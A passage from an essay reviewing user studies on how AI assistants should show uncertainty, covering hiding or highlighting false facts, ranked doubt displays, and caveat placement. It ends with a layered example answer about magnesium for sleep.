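A designer could remove doubtful content instead of marking it. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 IBM employees, who each completed four tasks. They asked participants to imagine being a journalist writing about an unfamiliar person, with their professional reputation at risk. Participants read a ChatGPT biography of the person, with a link to the person's Wikipedia page, and judged whether one statement about the person was correct. The biographies contained 34 separate facts on average, of which 43% were false.

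Each participant saw one of five versions. The baseline had no marks. The "transparent" version highlighted the false facts in orange, and the "attention" version highlighted the true ones in blue. The "opaque" version cut the false facts and left "[..]" in their place. The "ambiguity" version made them vague enough to be true, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

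| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Rated correctness of the answer (1–5) | Judged the statement correctly (%) | Opened Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78 | 58 |
| False facts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66 | 37 |
| True facts highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78 | 60 |
| False facts removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86 | 59 |
| False facts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90 | 56 |

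People trusted the two versions that hid errors significantly more than the other three. They also rated these answers as more correct, and no less relevant, concise, complete or coherent. Hiding errors significantly improved their judgements of the test statement only relative to the version that highlighted errors, not the plain baseline. The versions made no significant difference to how often people opened Wikipedia or whether they wanted to use the system.

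The finding about quality is weaker than it sounds, because with about 30 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The version with facts removed had the lowest rating for completeness (3.07, compared with 3.45 for the baseline). Participants also knew nothing about the people in the biographies, so they couldn't tell if something important was missing. Someone who asks an assistant about magnesium likewise might not notice if it left out the kidney warning.

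People were right to trust the answers more when errors were hidden, because those answers were more accurate. Human annotators had checked every fact, and the researchers edited the vague versions by hand, so no known errors remained. The experiment therefore compared accurate answers with answers that were 43% wrong. That comparison provides little evidence about how an assistant should treat a claim when nobody knows whether it is true.

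A deployed system would have to guess which facts to hide. Suppose its detector catches 70% of the false facts and wrongly flags 30% of the true ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. In an average biography from the study, with about 15 false facts and 19 true ones, it would hide about ten false facts and six true ones. About a quarter of the remaining 18 or so would still be false, and nothing in the text would mark them. If readers trusted this text as much as the hand-corrected versions, the extra trust would be overreliance.

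Hiding errors may also make people worse at knowing when to doubt an AI's answers. Participants rated how well they understood when the answers might be wrong. The average was 3.69 with false facts highlighted, 3.12 with them removed and 2.97 with them made vague. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they are in the direction we'd expect if hiding errors removes a warning sign.

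The judgement task may also have favoured hiding. The false statements came from the same lists of facts as the biographies, so participants had good reason to reject any statement they couldn't find in the cleaned text, even if they had learned nothing about the person.

Do and Geyer don't recommend hiding doubtful claims for high-stakes decisions, and they suggest a compromise, a form of layered answer, in which readers can hover over the text to see what the system has hidden. This would suit a doubtful detail, such as the year someone moved to Paris. But if the doubtful claim is the answer itself, removing it leaves nothing, and making it vague produces an evasive reply such as "Magnesium may affect sleep".

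### Ranking the doubts

A long answer can contain more doubtful claims than anyone would check. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) began by asking 12 daily users of language models to read long answers and mark whatever seemed uncertain. These readers wanted to see the most doubtful parts first and open the details when they needed them, rather than see every warning at once.

The team then built U-Lens, which highlights doubtful passages in an answer and lists them beside it, with the most doubtful at the top. Clicking on one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking the model to clarify. For words, sentences and longer passages, the priority score is

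> priority = 1 − estimated probability that the evidence supports the passage

The estimate comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to 7,059 labelled passages, using signals recorded while the model was writing. U-Lens also flags statements that seem to conflict. One reader in the early study had noticed that an object was first observed in 1054 according to one sentence and first detected in 1968 according to another.

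Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tested U-Lens against a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to prepare background material for a teammate and could check only five statements. With U-Lens, they took an average of 22 minutes instead of 29, and wasted an average of 0.13 checks instead of 1.75 on statements without errors. They also found the work less demanding and wrote better notes for the teammate. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly, compared with 62.5% with the simpler display, but this difference could have been due to chance.

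So U-Lens clearly saved effort, but any gain in accuracy is uncertain. The measures also covered only the statements people chose to check, and several participants worried about errors in the rest. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way" they would have verified it. Six said following the marks could interrupt their reading of the whole answer, and eight found the cards too detailed or repetitive.

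People checking a document for a colleague will spend 20 minutes on this, but someone asking about magnesium won't. An assistant could still use ranking for short answers, though it would need to rank caveats by how much harm a reader could come to without them. U-Lens ranks passages by how likely they are to be wrong, so it would put the warning about kidney disease last, because that warning is almost certainly right. If the model hadn't written the warning, it wouldn't be on the list at all.

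### A score for the answer, the step or the word

Designers who show a model's confidence also have to decide whether to show it for the whole answer or for its parts. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw the words of the answer shaded red, darker where uncertainty was greater. Everyone could open links or search the web before answering.

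| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI (%) | Answered correctly (%) | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 66 | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 66 | 62 | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 67 | 65 | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73 | 65 | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, faster or slower. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The increase was similar for right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less sure of their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the AI.

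People who saw the diagram of steps searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without any display, and their odds of clicking a link were less than half as high. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated studying the diagram as checking. A carefully organised lower layer in a layered answer could also make readers feel they have verified the answer when they have only read more of what the same model wrote.

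The word scores measured how probable the model rated each next word, which isn't the same as how likely the sentence is to be true. A model writes long words in pieces and gives each piece a probability. The researchers averaged the logarithms of these probabilities, so a word in three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would count as 71% certain, or 29% uncertain. If the model splits its probability between "about" and "roughly", the word it picks will be red even when the sentence is sound. Some participants found the shading helpful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

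The experiment can't isolate the effect of fineness, because each level also had its own method of estimating uncertainty and its own kind of picture. The researchers defend this as realistic. They also didn't correct the model's overconfidence, and a better signal might have helped more. But the difficulty of the questions limited how much checking could help. One participant reported carefully verifying everything through web searches, yet got only half the answers right. For hard medical questions, advising people to ask a pharmacist may be more useful than telling them to check the answer themselves.

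### Where to put a caveat

Designers can put a caveat in at least five places, and no experiment has compared them all. A general disclaimer, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, takes up almost no attention. It may help, since Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which statements about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. Many participants in their own study checked answers even without any display, because they already knew that chatbots make errors. But a general disclaimer is the same on every answer, so it can't include a caveat specific to one answer, such as a warning about kidneys.

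A hedge or caveat inside the sentence is the hardest to miss, because the reader has to pass it to reach the answer. The bracketed numbers in Wintle's experiment are the best evidence for putting it there. The wording still has to be strong enough to notice, unlike "estimated". *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot study in which six participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of answers that didn't. With so few participants, this is only a hint that a hedge at the top can lead readers to the layer below.

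Highlights have the poorest record. Highlighting errors in orange gave no measurable benefit in Do and Geyer's experiment, and in the study of medical questions, shading individual words increased agreement with wrong answers. A highlight shows where a problem might be but not what it is. People also use highlighters to mark what matters, so some readers may mistake the colour for emphasis. Unmarked text may also look safe, as users of U-Lens feared.

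The value of an expandable note depends on how many people open it. About one in eight people opened the table of intelligence terms. In four of Do and Geyer's five groups, people opened the Wikipedia link in 56% to 60% of tasks. Opening it was optional, but the researchers had told them to assume Wikipedia was accurate, and the scenario put their reputation at risk. Everyday use is probably closer to one in eight, especially as some people who get their news from chatbots admit they scan the citations without opening them. Readers who do open a source may not find support for the answer. Sohn and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't back it up.

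An assistant could also ask about the user's situation, such as "Do you have kidney disease?" If the user says no, the assistant can leave the warning out of later answers, making them shorter and more accurate for that user. But some people won't reply, some don't know that their kidneys are failing, and some won't want to tell a company about their health. None of these studies tested such a question, so the case for it rests on judgement. It is safest to include the warning along with the question, because a user who ignores the question still needs the warning.

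### The magnesium answer in layers

Applied to magnesium, these findings suggest a first layer like this:

> Magnesium might help you sleep, but probably not much. There have been few trials, and most were small or poorly reported. If you have kidney disease or take other medicines, it's safer to ask a pharmacist before trying it. Does either of those apply to you?

Below it are three lines that stay in view, each of which opens to show more:

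| Line in view | Text that opens beneath it |
|---|---|
| It may help more if your diet is low in magnesium | The best-known result comes from people in their sixties, most of whom ate too little magnesium. |
| Specialists disagree about recommending it | Some reviewers call it likely to be useful for mild insomnia. Others find too little good evidence to decide. |
| In the largest recent trial, people took 250 mg a day for four weeks | If you notice no difference after a month, there is little reason to continue. High doses can cause diarrhoea, nausea and cramps. |

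A final link, "See the trial results", leads to a table in the style of GRADE:

| Outcome | Magnesium compared with a placebo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fall asleep | 17 minutes shorter (95% confidence interval 7 to 27) | Two trials, 55 older people, low or very low quality |
| Time asleep | 16 minutes longer, possibly by chance | Trials in older people, low or very low quality |
| Insomnia score out of 28 | Improved by 3.9 points, compared with 2.3 | One trial, 155 adults who slept poorly |

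The most important choice was to put the weakness of the trials and the kidney warning in the first layer. There is good evidence that many people won't open the layers below, though most of that evidence comes from documents other than chatbot answers. Choosing which caveats to put first is a matter of judgement. The decision rule favours the warning because the few readers it affects have a lot to lose. "Other medicines" covers far more people than kidney disease does, and a designer who thought the interactions too minor could reasonably move that mention down a layer.

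The first layer describes the trials instead of opening with "I'm not sure", and the evidence for that choice is mixed. First-person doubt protected readers best in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but people think less of human advisers who express it. A fact about the trials gives readers something they can check, and having something to check helped people catch errors in the puzzle game that Poelitz and colleagues studied. Nobody has compared the two kinds of caveat on a question like this one. Either kind is probably a small risk for the company, since marking an answer as low-confidence barely lowered a chatbot's ratings in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

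Leaving the 17 minutes out of the first layer goes against some of the evidence, which shows that readers understand numbers better than words such as "might" and "probably", and that a range reduces trust only slightly. But the range from 7 to 27 minutes accounts only for chance variation in two weak trials, and people would probably remember the figures and repeat them as fact. In the table, the rating appears beside them. The prediction about what people would remember is a judgement, and a designer could test it by asking readers a week later what they had learned.

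The lines in the middle layer are full sentences because readers learn nothing from a label such as "More about the evidence" unless they open it. If the line is "Specialists disagree about recommending it", anyone who glances down the page sees the caveat. This is an inference from how seldom people click, and no experiment has tested it on an assistant's answers. The last layer follows medical practice and contains nothing an ordinary reader needs to decide whether to try a cheap supplement.

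A voice assistant would have only the first layer, and so would a sister who receives the answer in a text message. The answer's first three sentences therefore have to make sense on their own. They come to 37 words, about six times as many as "Yes, magnesium helps you fall asleep". Only a test with real users could show whether a tired person will read that far.
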